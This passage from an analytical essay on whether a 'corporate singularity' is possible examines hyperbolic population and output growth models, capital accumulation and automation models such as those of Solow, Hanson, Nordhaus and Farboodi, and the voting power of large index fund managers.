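where N is world population and a and k are constants. This is the growth equation with B = 1/k, and its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date at which N goes to infinity. The best fit had k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, with a margin of five and a half years either way. Since k is so close to 1, the formula roughly amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. For 1900 it gives 1.5 billion people, and the true figure was about 1.6 billion.

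The doubling time is about half the time left, so it was 33 years in 1960 and would have been about five in 2016. The paper prints a slightly lower factor than its equation implies, which is probably why *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives 30 years for 1960. By the end of 2025 the population would have been doubling about every six months.

The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), calls the exact day a joke that the margin of error cannot support. The formula itself predicted population well for some time.

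| Year | Formula, mid-year | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |

For about thirty years after publication, the real population was slightly above the formula's predictions. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to become less accurate around 1993, which fits these figures. Anyone can fit a curve to the past, so three decades of decent forecasts are stronger evidence for a formula. Even so, a reader in 1990 who trusted the formula for another thirty years because of that record would have been badly wrong.

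Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected some limit to intervene. The text supports this, with its joke that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death" and its closing proposal for a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population that would hold the average family to just above two children. Cohen objects that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is also fair, because the paper mentions laws and heavy taxes as ways to reduce family size, but in most countries family size fell without them.

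### Population, output and share prices

A corporate singularity concerns the economy, which population measures only indirectly. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, extended the test to world output and share prices. They used United Nations population figures and DeLong's estimates of world output, both starting from the year 0. For share prices, they used the Dow Jones index of American shares, which other researchers had extended back to 1790, the S&P index from 1871, and several regional indices from 1920. All of these had grown faster than exponentially, and Johansen and Sornette concluded that population and the economy were heading for the same critical date, 2052, give or take ten years.

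The date is less certain than that margin suggests. Johansen and Sornette found that many different curves fitted the data almost equally well, because a later date combined with a different exponent gives nearly the same curve. When they fitted a simple curve without fixing the date in advance, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P. They reached 2052 by adding oscillations that become more frequent as the critical date approaches. They had theoretical reasons for expecting such oscillations, but extra terms always make a curve fit better.

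The agreement between population and output is also weaker evidence than it looks. Estimates of world output for early centuries are largely population estimates multiplied by a guess at average income, so the two series are bound to look alike. The share indices do not depend on population estimates, and they are the most relevant series for a corporate singularity because they track the value of large companies. But they stop in 2000, at the top of the dot-com boom, and American share prices fell by nearly half over the next two and a half years.

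The fits for output and share prices also have a technical problem. Johansen and Sornette fitted their curve to the logarithm of each series, which describes growth even faster than hyperbolic. In the simplest version of the fit, the result depends on the units, because the logarithms of output in dollars and in billions of dollars differ by a constant and so cannot both follow the same simple power law.

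Population growth was already slowing when Johansen and Sornette wrote. It had peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1970, about eighty years before their critical date. They did not see this as a refutation. In their view, which Sandberg cites, singularities are idealisations that foreshadow a change of regime, and they suggested that humanity had already entered the transition. They may be right. But if faster growth means that the singularity is approaching and slower growth means that the transition has begun, it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory.

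### A faster curve from about 1700

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that no single curve fits human population from 10,000 BC to 2023. From 10,000 to 3000 BC, population grew exponentially but very slowly, nearly tripling every 2,800 years. The growth rate then began to rise, but so slowly that the curve would not have reached infinity until 3130. Around 1700, population switched to a much steeper curve that would have reached infinity in 2030. If it had stayed on the earlier curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today instead of 8 billion.

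His method is to plot 1/N against time. On a hyperbolic curve with k = 1, N equals a constant divided by the time left before the blow-up date, so 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on that date. An exponential growth curve plotted the same way flattens out and never reaches zero. From about 1800 to 2000, the points for world population lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it.

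Yakovenko predicts that population will peak instead of becoming infinite. He argues that hyperbolic growth had to stop once its time scale became as short as a human life. On a hyperbolic curve, the time population would take to grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its current rate equals the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. Three centuries ago that time was 300 years, and by now it would be far shorter than a lifetime. Population cannot keep following the curve because people take a couple of decades to grow up and have children.

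This plausibly explains the slowdown, but he goes much further and forecasts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The World Bank series he uses stood at 8.06 billion in 2023, and the world has been adding roughly 70 million people a year, so the population has probably passed his maximum already. The fall would require deaths to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year. About 60 million people die each year now, so even with an ageing population, births would almost have to stop. The United Nations' 2024 projection, which puts the peak in the mid-2080s, is much more believable.

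### Did industrial capitalism cause the change?

Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right about the timing, the case for a corporate singularity in the market sense is stronger, because modern firms and markets might have shaped a process that switched curves around 1700 but could hardly have shaped one that had followed the same curve since the time of Christ.

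His evidence for the cause is that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 18 parts per million for each extra billion people. Two quantities that both rise slowly and then steeply tend to match whatever the reason, so even this striking match doesn't establish the cause. His explanation is especially doubtful for the early part of the period. His two curves cross in 1693, when there were no working steam engines of any importance and the first cotton mills were decades away. China's population roughly doubled in the eighteenth century without factories or railways, helped by internal peace, newly cleared land and crops from the Americas such as maize and sweet potatoes. That increase was a large part of the world's population growth in that century.

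DeLong's index of technology, which has its sharpest break around 1870, fits industry and the modern corporation better. The two dates are compatible because population growth absorbed most of the gains from better technology before 1870.

A bigger difficulty is that the fast regime ended. Population growth slowed after 1970, and growth in world output has not returned to the pace of the 1960s. Over the same decades, China, India and the former Soviet bloc opened to markets, and companies extended their supply chains across the world. If the spread of capitalism were enough to make growth accelerate, those decades should have had the fastest growth.

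### The case for one accelerating curve

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the acceleration in 1993. His account resembles von Foerster's, but it relies on ideas rather than coalitions. A plough or a crop rotation takes about as much effort to invent whether a thousand people use it or a million. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what any of them discovers.

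The mathematics is short. Let A be the level of technology and N the population, and let output be A·N^α. The exponent α is below 1 because land is limited, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per head is then A·N^(α−1). Now assume, as Thomas Malthus did, that people have more children whenever income rises above subsistence, so that output per head always returns to the same level. For that to happen,

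growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

Finally, assume that technology improves in proportion to the number of potential inventors, so that the growth rate of A is c·N for some constant c. Then

growth rate of N = c·N / (1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to population, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1.

Kremer also tested whether more people means more ideas by comparing several populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last Ice Age. If it does, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500 and after, and they had. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia, which was ahead of Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the people had died out. These are only a handful of cases, and the regions differed in more than size, for example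 in their wild plants and animals. Still, the ranking does not depend on guesses about ancient population totals.

David Roodman fitted a more flexible model in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Growth in his model follows the hyperbolic equation on average, but random shocks continually push it up or down. The shocks allow for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, which a perfectly smooth curve cannot account for. Roodman's best estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BC was 0.55, and output reached infinity by 2047 in half of his simulated futures.

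With B at 0.55, growth doesn't need any new cause to become explosive, since six doublings of output would raise the world's growth rate from 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. But on a smooth curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have to be growing at almost 9 percent a year in 2026, about three times the actual rate.

### The case for a few separate jumps

Garfinkel (2020) examined the data behind this view in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found very little support for it. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a trend that had been building for ten thousand years.

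His main complaint is that much of the ancient data is close to invention. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The case for a long-run trend depends on growth having accelerated before industry existed, and small changes in the estimates can reverse that result. If there were 4.5 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in AD 1500, then average growth was faster after AD 1 than before it using Kremer's figure of 170 million for AD 1, but slower using Johansen and Sornette's figure of about 300 million.

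| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.036% | 0.061% |
| 300 million | 0.042% | 0.023% |

The growth rate rose by about two-thirds if the lower figure is right, and fell by almost half if the higher one is. No census covers most of the world in AD 1, so historians cannot firmly rule out either figure.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological population estimates based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, and found them to be slight evidence against steady acceleration. He adds that Kremer's model may not predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data, and that it probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

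In a long reply, one reader accepts most of Garfinkel's points about the data but disputes his conclusions. Discarding the figures for AD 1 to 1500 removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, but those centuries were also among the worst fits for that theory. The remaining data show very slow growth in the distant past and fast, well-documented acceleration after 1500. The reader says that a few separate exponentials fit the period after 1500 terribly. They also need more adjustable parameters than a single curve, which should improve the fit even if the theory is false. The reader also distrusts the radiocarbon series, because people who change their way of life leave different remains behind.

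The reply makes a convincing case that bad data cannot establish separate jumps any more than a smooth trend. It is less convincing about the period after 1500, because the world total can accelerate for centuries even if no part of it does. As the reader mentions in a later comment, a small part of the world may grow faster than the rest, and the total speeds up as that part's share increases. For example, 1 percent of the world economy might be industrial and grow at 3 percent a year, while the rest grows at 0.3 percent.

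| Years elapsed | Industrial share | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 67% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 97% | 2.9% |

Neither sector's growth rate ever changes, and the acceleration in the last column ends once industry has spread almost everywhere. Someone who saw only the first two centuries of that column might fit a hyperbola to it and forecast an explosion. In reality, growth in the industrial countries did speed up during the nineteenth century, but the spread of industry from a small corner of Europe must still explain a good part of the rise in world growth. It also explains why that rise would stop.

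The economist Robin Hanson worked out a version of the separate-jumps view in 2000. He argued that the economy has passed through three modes of growth, each roughly exponential. It doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted, every thousand years when they farmed, and every fifteen years under industry. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before, and the economy grew a few hundredfold before the next began. Hanson took this pattern as a weak hint that a fourth mode could appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

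"Weak" is the right word, since three modes provide only two transitions from which to predict a third. At the current growth rate of 3.1 percent a year, the economy also doubles in about 23 years, rather than the fifteen that the industrial mode implies. The reply to Garfinkel also says that the recent slowdown is surprising under Hanson's theory, though much less so than under Roodman's.

Both sides of the dispute pose a problem for supporters of a corporate singularity. If one hyperbolic curve runs from the first farmers to the present, growth does feed on itself, but it did so long before there were corporations, and firms are only the latest organisations to take part. If industry instead brought a separate jump, there is a better case that firms and markets caused it, but growth within the industrial era is roughly exponential and isn't heading for infinity. The market sense needs industrial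 capitalism to have started a new process that goes on accelerating, and the figures since 1960 are the best evidence on whether it has.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

In Kremer's loop, more people produce more ideas, more ideas produce more output, and more output supports more people. The last step no longer holds. A farming society that doubled its output eventually had about twice as many people, and so twice as many potential inventors, at much the same standard of living. In modern societies, higher output makes people richer, and they usually have fewer children.

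Demographers call the change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, thanks to better food, sanitation and medicine, and population grows quickly because birth rates are still high. Then birth rates fall too. Parents who expect their children to survive don't need to have as many. Schooling makes each child more expensive, families who have left farming need less help from children, and women with better-paid work give up more income to stay at home. Contraception makes smaller families easier to achieve. Birth rates have also dropped sharply in some fairly poor countries, such as Bangladesh, so income is not the whole explanation. But in general, birth rates fall as incomes rise, which is the opposite of what Malthus assumed. World population growth has fallen from about 2 percent a year in the 1960s to less than 1 percent now.

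Output growth has slowed as well. It averaged about 5 percent a year in the 1960s. The chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the pace of recent years at around 3.3 percent, before war in the Middle East interrupted it (*3Q World Economic Outlook*, 2026). *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) gives the IMF's October figures as 3.5 percent for 2025, 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. Fewer births account for about one percentage point of the decline since the 1960s. The rest is slower growth in output per person, for which economists have several competing explanations, including the end of postwar recovery in Europe and Japan.

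With B at 0.55, an economy growing at 5 percent a year would reach infinite output in 36 years, so a forecaster who trusted that value in 1965 would have expected the singularity around 2001. World output has grown between six and seven times since the mid-1960s, which under the hyperbolic equation should have nearly tripled the growth rate, to about 14 percent.

The theory ties acceleration to the size of the economy, so the length of the slowdown since the mid-1960s should be measured in doublings of the economy rather than in years. Sixty years is a short time in a history of twelve thousand, but the economy has doubled nearly three times in that period. World population, by comparison, took more than 1,600 years to double once after AD 1. Random shocks could still explain the slowdown, as Roodman's model allows, but they would have to have lasted through a very large amount of growth.

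### What renewed acceleration would look like

None of this rules out a new acceleration. The loop broke because higher output stopped leading to more people, and it could start again if output began to produce ideas in some other way, for instance through machines that do research. The growth averages below, which start from 3.1 percent a year, show how long the effect would take to appear in the figures over the coming decades.

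| Decade | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth, B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Second | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Third | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Fourth | 3.1% | 7.8% |

The difference in the first decade is 0.3 percentage points, which is smaller than the drop in world growth between 2025 and 2026, so one good decade would prove almost nothing. A second decade of growth above 4 percent would be suggestive, and a third above 5 percent would exceed the growth rate of the 1960s. If Hanson is right, thirty years of statistics would be unnecessary, because growth would jump to an unprecedented rate within a few years and then settle there.

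Recoveries and catch-up growth can both look like acceleration. The IMF expects world growth to rise from 3.1 percent in 2026 to 3.4 percent in 2027, but this is a rebound from a war, and the forecast assumes that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March. Poor countries can grow at 8 or 10 percent a year for decades by adopting existing technology, as China did, and this raises the world average until they have caught up. The richest countries have much less to copy, so their growth is a better test of whether there is real acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown at close to 2 percent a year for about a century and a half, through the arrival of electricity, cars, computers and the internet. Kurtenbach reports that the IMF expects total American growth, which includes population growth, to be 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, even with a boom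 in artificial intelligence. If American income per person grew at 4 percent a year for a decade, and faster still in the next, that would be the first strong sign in modern data that growth in the richest countries was causing still faster growth.

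## Whether capital accumulation alone can produce runaway growth

Growth once reinforced itself through population, and it might do so again through capital. Firms that earn more can build more machines, and competition pushes them to build them. Economists have studied versions of this idea since the 1950s, and in their standard model, growth from reinvestment alone fades out.

### Diminishing returns

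The economist Robert Solow published that model in 1956. With a fixed workforce and fixed technology, its simplest form is

Y = A·K^α

Y is yearly output, K is the stock of capital, and A stands for technology and the workforce together. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. In a competitive economy, α equals capital's share of national income, because the owner of each machine is paid what the machine adds to output. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) charts an American capital share that has stayed between 30 and 42 percent since 1948. If α is 0.35, doubling the capital stock multiplies output by about 1.27 (2^0.35). A bakery that buys a second oven without hiring a second baker will sell more bread, but far less than twice as much.

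Wear and tear does double when capital doubles. If a country saves a share s of its output and loses a share δ of its capital each year, then

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

If a country saves 24 percent of its output and starts with capital worth three years' output, saving adds 8 percent to its capital in the first year. If 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, its capital grows by 3 percent that year. How fast capital grows after that depends on α.

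| Years elapsed | α = 0.35 | α = 1 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 8.1% |
| 150 | almost 0 | 3.0% | 19% |

With α at 0.35, output ends up 29 percent higher than it began. By then the country spends all its savings on replacing worn-out equipment. Doubling the saving rate would eventually raise output by another 45 percent, and then growth would stop again.

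A fairly small difference in returns to capital separates steady growth from a finite-time singularity. When α is exactly 1, which economists call constant returns to capital, doubling capital doubles output, and growth continues at a constant rate forever. When α is 1.1, doubling capital raises output by 114 percent, so each round of investment yields a higher return than the last, and output in the formula becomes infinite after about 196 years.

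Competition may force Marx's mill owners to reinvest nearly everything they earn, but that only keeps the saving rate, s, high. A high saving rate lets output grow further before growth fades, but whether growth fades at all depends on α.

Real economies have kept growing, and in Solow's model this is because technology, A, keeps improving. Better technology raises output, higher output raises saving, and higher saving increases capital. DeLong estimates that capital has long stayed near three years' output, which fits this account well but would also fit constant returns to capital.

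### How easily machines replace workers

The exponent α can rise or fall from 0.35 as capital accumulates, depending on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms use σ percent more machines per worker. A conventional lorry needs a driver, so a haulage firm gains little from owning more lorries than it has drivers, and σ is close to zero. A supermarket can replace cashiers with self-service tills much more easily, so σ is higher.

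The usual formula is

Y = (0.35·K^ρ + 0.65·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is labour, and all three quantities start at 1. When σ = 1, the formula becomes Solow's, with α = 0.35. The table shows output when capital grows enormously and labour stays at 1.

| Capital | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.46 | 2.24 | 3.09 |
| 100 times | 1.53 | 5.01 | 17.2 |
| 1,000 times | 1.54 | 11.2 | 137 |

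When σ is 0.5, no amount of capital can raise output by more than about 54 percent, because there aren't enough workers to use it. When σ is 2, the last tenfold increase in capital raises output eightfold, which is close to constant returns.

According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), long-run growth requires technology that makes labour more productive if the elasticity is 1 or less, but capital accumulation can sustain growth by itself if the elasticity is above some threshold higher than 1.

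That threshold is hard to reach with ordinary figures. In the example country, capital worth £100 produces about £12 of output a year without workers' help and loses £5 of its value to wear. Even if machines could replace workers perfectly, the country would have to save more than 43 percent of its output to keep growing, and few countries save that much. Machines that produced twice as much for the same cost would halve the required saving rate, so growth through accumulation is much easier to sustain when the machines also improve.

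The formula itself overstates what substitution can do. In *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, Nakano and Nishimura (2025) give an example of two industries that supply each other with most of what they use, with σ at 1.5. If each becomes about two-thirds more productive, prices fall to zero and production needs almost no labour. Nakano and Nishimura warn that this result comes from the unlimited substitution built into the formula. An elasticity estimated from small changes in how firms use machines may be of very little use for predicting the behaviour of an economy with hardly any workers.

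### Hanson's slow and fast modes

Solow's model takes the saving rate as given. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what determines that rate. He defined capital as anything that helps to make things people want, including a musician's skills and the results of research.

Investment has a demand side and a supply side. On the demand side, technology offers a range of projects, which investors take up from the best downwards. The worst project that anyone still undertakes sets the market return. On the supply side, people have to be willing to wait. The return they require is

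r = p + a·g

Here p is impatience, which Hanson puts at 3 percent a year; g is the growth of consumption per person; and a is risk aversion, which he puts at about 1. Growth matters because people who expect to be much richer later would rather spend now, and will save only for a higher return.

Investors also don't receive everything their projects produce, since others can copy a good idea. If they keep a share i of the total return R, and population grows at rate n, Hanson's equations combine to give

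R = (p − a·n) / (i − a·s)

where s is now the share of all capital, skills included, that goes into making more capital. Hanson assumes that i is one half. With his population growth of 1.4 percent, the top of the fraction is 1.6 percent, and the bottom approaches zero as s approaches 50 percent.

| Share of capital making more capital | Total return | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 10% | 3.4% |
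| 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 49% | 160% | 78% |

This gives the economy two modes. In the slow mode, better technology mostly leads people to save more, and the market return stays near the level that impatient people demand. In the fast mode, people already save nearly as much as they can, so better technology raises returns instead, and growth can become extremely fast.

Hanson estimated that saving stood at 34 percent of its limit in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. A straight line through these figures reaches 100 percent in about 2150. Bostrom, commenting on the essay, objected that the line rests on only three usable points. He also suggested that people may save more than they did in 1750 because they are less likely to have their savings taken by a monarch or to die in a plague. Hanson did not defend the extrapolation and said he did not expect more detailed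 data to support it.

Hanson's argument about technology holds up better. He thinks a few spectacularly profitable projects would not move the economy into the fast mode, because investors race to get them. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it very attractive investments, but it had won that control in an open contest, where the large prize made rivals try harder. In such races, competitors start as soon as a project promises an ordinary return, so they lose the extra profit that waiting would have brought. Growth speeds up only if technology improves the least profitable projects that people still undertake, so the technology has to be useful almost everywhere.

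Bottlenecks make runaway growth harder. The cost of computers fell very quickly, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and a particular line of work did not. Hanson concluded that no single technology was likely to bring on the fast growth mode soon, although many technologies together might do so over several decades. For that to happen, investment would also have to benefit outsiders on average, and population growth would have to stay below about twice its rate at the time.

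Labour doesn't appear separately in this model because Hanson counts it as capital. Runaway growth therefore requires skills to multiply as fast as machines. People take years to learn a trade and can't copy what they know into someone else's head, so scarce labour is still one of his bottlenecks.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus treats labour separately and lets the machines improve. In his main simulation, the workforce is constant, σ is 1.25, and information capital, such as computers and software, becomes 10 percent more productive every year. Firms use more and more of it, its share of income climbs towards 100 percent, and growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. By year 80, wages are growing at 200 percent a year, although workers' share of income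 is approaching zero.

The growth rate in this model has no ceiling, but output is finite at every date, so this isn't a finite-time singularity in the strict sense. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, notes that Nordhaus's tests don't distinguish this kind of growth from a finite-time singularity. The difference hardly matters in practice, since growth of 200 percent a year would transform the world either way.

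Easy substitution by consumers would raise growth much less. If consumers shifted their spending towards the fastest-improving goods, overall growth could rise to the pace of those industries but no higher. American spending has moved slightly away from these goods since 1929, which has lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

In a revised draft of the paper, Nordhaus (2017) lists six signs an economy should show if it is on the explosive path, and looks for them in American data.

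| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | Failed |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Failed |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed |
| Official figures are missing a surge in productivity | Failed |

The elasticity of substitution matters most, and estimates of it are so close to 1 that Nordhaus couldn't tell whether the true value was higher or lower. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s, but he checked for a surge that the statistics had missed by examining industries that use information technology without producing it. Unrecorded improvements in computers should show up there as unexplained productivity, but he found no general surge.

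Two of the tests were passed, but only weakly. Capital's share of income had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, and in his simulation growth passes 20 percent a year when that share reaches about 80 percent. At the recent pace, the share would reach that level around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

The lack of an accelerating rise in the ratio between capital and output counts for less than the other failures. Late in Nordhaus's own model, output becomes proportional to capital after adjusting for quality, so the ratio should level off.

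The final version, Nordhaus (2021), still concluded that the singularity is not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated the exercise. It keeps three of his six signs and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the rest, including the capital-output ratio, which the Lab thinks would eventually fall as each machine produced more. As of July 2026, two of its twelve indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence, and six were neutral, including the growth of output and of productivity. The Lab saw "no decisive evidence".

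The two strong results are less striking than they sound. They are capital's share of income, which is also one of Nordhaus's two passes, and the share of software and research in business assets. The Lab describes both as continuing old upward trends, which can count as strong evidence because it compares recent values with each indicator's level in 2010. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on overall productivity have been small so far. They think the recent pickup in American productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. A singularity could still be coming, since Nordhaus's simulated economy also looks ordinary for decades, but most of the signs that would distinguish it from ordinary growth are missing.

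### Data and capital together

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a more recent model that produces a true finite-time singularity without assuming that capital easily replaces labour in the economy as a whole. The model divides production into many tasks, and firms perform each one with machines or workers, whichever is cheaper. Doing a task also generates data about it, such as recordings of how drivers handle a junction, and this data makes machines better at that task. Additional data helps less as it accumulates, but it never wears out.

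If the capital stock is fixed, growth stays finite. Under most of the conditions that Farboodi and colleagues consider, machines take over nearly every task in the end, but the last stages are slow, because each halving of the workers' remaining share takes longer than the one before. If capital can accumulate too, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Once machines do almost everything, output is roughly A·K, where A is now the productivity of machines. Then

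dY/dt ≥ (s·A − δ)·Y

because investment adds s·Y to the capital stock, wear removes δ·K, and each unit of capital produces A. More output generates more data, and more data raises A. If A rises in proportion to Y^ω, with ω above zero, output grows approximately as s·Y^(1+ω) once wear becomes unimportant. This is the hyperbolic growth equation with B equal to ω.

The crucial assumption is that capital can fully replace labour within every task. Tasks may still depend heavily on each other. A hospital needs both surgery and cleaning, and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. But if machines can eventually do both, the hospital no longer needs people for either. In Nordhaus's model, workers always keep some part in production and become rich because each has so much equipment to work with. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, wages stagnate in the long run because machines keep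 taking over tasks as they get better at them.

The result also depends on the assumption that data is permanent, which guarantees that even a stagnant economy keeps learning until its machines are productive enough for saving to outpace wear. Real data often goes out of date. Records of how people booked holidays in 1995 are of little use to a travel company now. If data decayed, an economy might get stuck before reaching that point. Farboodi and colleagues also keep the list of tasks fixed in their main model, though they suggest that people could keep a temporary advantage in new tasks, for which there is little data.

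"Finite" doesn't mean soon, either. With ω at 0.05 and growth starting at 3 percent a year, the singularity would be several centuries away.

### Two hundred years of automation

Firms in Solow's model compete, reinvest and sell at market prices, but growth from reinvestment still fades. The models of Nordhaus and of Farboodi and colleagues add machines that can replace workers, and they produce runaway growth. In these models, markets do not produce runaway growth without the automation of labour.

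A supporter of the market sense could reply that capitalism has always involved automation, so the market has been removing its own bottleneck all along. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation, much as Farrell and Shalizi do.

But as Aghion and his co-authors also point out, growth rates and capital's share of income were fairly constant for most of the twentieth century. Partial automation can explain this. Suppose every product needs ten hours of work, and machines take over nine of them at no cost. Each worker can now make ten times as much, but output can't grow further without more workers or a way to automate the last hour. Nordhaus gives the similar example of aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot makes it infinite. New kinds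 of work have also kept appearing, and people usually do them at first.

How much work machines can do therefore matters far more than how eagerly firms invest. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses one model of the American economy to compare several paths for AI up to 2030. On the most modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. On the most extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth rises to 15 percent a year. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but both take place in a market economy.

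### Knowledge and market reach

The best objection to all this is that firms accumulate knowledge as well as machines, and, as in Kremer's model, any number of people can use the same idea at once. If a country doubled its ovens and bakers, it would double its bread, and if it also improved the recipe, it would get more than double. Some economists, including Paul Romer in the 1980s, have built growth models on this property, and under certain assumptions growth in these models accelerates without limit.

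With α at 0.35, doubling capital directly raises output by 27 percent. To reach constant returns, the knowledge that firms gain along the way would have to raise output by another 57 percent, and a singularity would require more than that. The historical record suggests that the true figure is no higher than 57 percent. Capital and output have grown at about the same rate over the long run, so even if investment had caused every improvement in technology, doubling capital would only have roughly doubled output, which means steady exponential growth. Since the workforce grew too, the real effect was probably smaller.

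Kendiukhov's model of self-improving AI uses the same growth equation as the historical models, and it too explodes only when B is above zero. According to Nordhaus, economists have not taken the explosive case seriously because productivity growth has not accelerated and because the models have to assume that extra research effort never brings diminishing returns. Research also requires people, so knowledge depends on scarce labour as much as haulage does, at least until machines can do research themselves.

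Market reach is a different kind of advantage. A program that costs £10 million to write costs £10 per customer if a million people buy it, and a penny per customer if a billion do. Growth is therefore extremely profitable for such a firm. But at a billion customers the gain is nearly exhausted, because adding more can reduce the cost per customer by at most another penny. Customers won from a rival may also add nothing to total output. Market reach can therefore make one firm much larger than its competitors while the economy grows at an ordinary pace.

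## Whether control is gathering in a few firms, and whether it can be reversed

Ownership could gather in very few hands even if output never accelerated. Welch thinks corporations are better placed to accumulate it than rich people, since most of the world's ten richest men will be dead within thirty years and some will give much of their money away. A corporation can buy its rivals, and it can also control assets it doesn't own. *Is a Corporate Singularity Possible?* suggests that three American investment companies, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, already have this kind of control at almost every large listed company.

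### Owning, managing and voting

Welch compares Walmart's market value of $817 billion with the $470 billion fortune of Elon Musk, the richest person. But a company's market value is the total price of its shares, which measures what its shareholders own. The Walton family owns close to half of Walmart, and Musk's fortune consists mostly of shares in his own companies. Walmart's own assets, including its shops and inventory, come to roughly $260 billion before debts are subtracted.

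The figure for BlackRock has a similar problem. Welch puts the assets it controls at $12 trillion, and ICFS, a finance website, gives about $14 trillion for the end of 2025. Nearly all of this money belongs to pension funds, insurers and ordinary savers. If the assets rise in value by a tenth, these clients get the gain and BlackRock gets a slightly larger fee. BlackRock's own shares are worth little more than one percent of what it manages.

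BlackRock does have voting power. Much of its clients' money is in index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500, in proportion to each company's market value. The fund is the legal shareholder, and its manager usually decides how to vote the shares.

According to Welch, anyone with about 8 percent of the votes effectively decides who sits on a company's board, and 8 percent is "precisely" what each of the three firms tends to hold. He gives no source for either claim. *$15.8 Trillion*, a blog post that adds up the firms' regulatory filings, puts Vanguard at about 11 percent of the American stock market, BlackRock at 9 and State Street at 5. These figures average about 8 percent, but none of the three firms holds that share.

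Suppose every share votes and a challenger is trying to unseat a director. If a shareholder with 8 percent of the votes supports the challenger, the challenger needs 42 of the remaining 92 percentage points, or about 46 percent of everyone else's votes, compared with about 54 percent without that support. An 8 percent holder therefore decides the result only when the other shareholders are almost evenly split. A group with 25 percent is much stronger, because it decides the result whenever the less popular side has at least a third of the remaining votes. Since a change in 2025, Delaware's company law generally doesn't count anyone with less than a third of the votes as a controlling shareholder.

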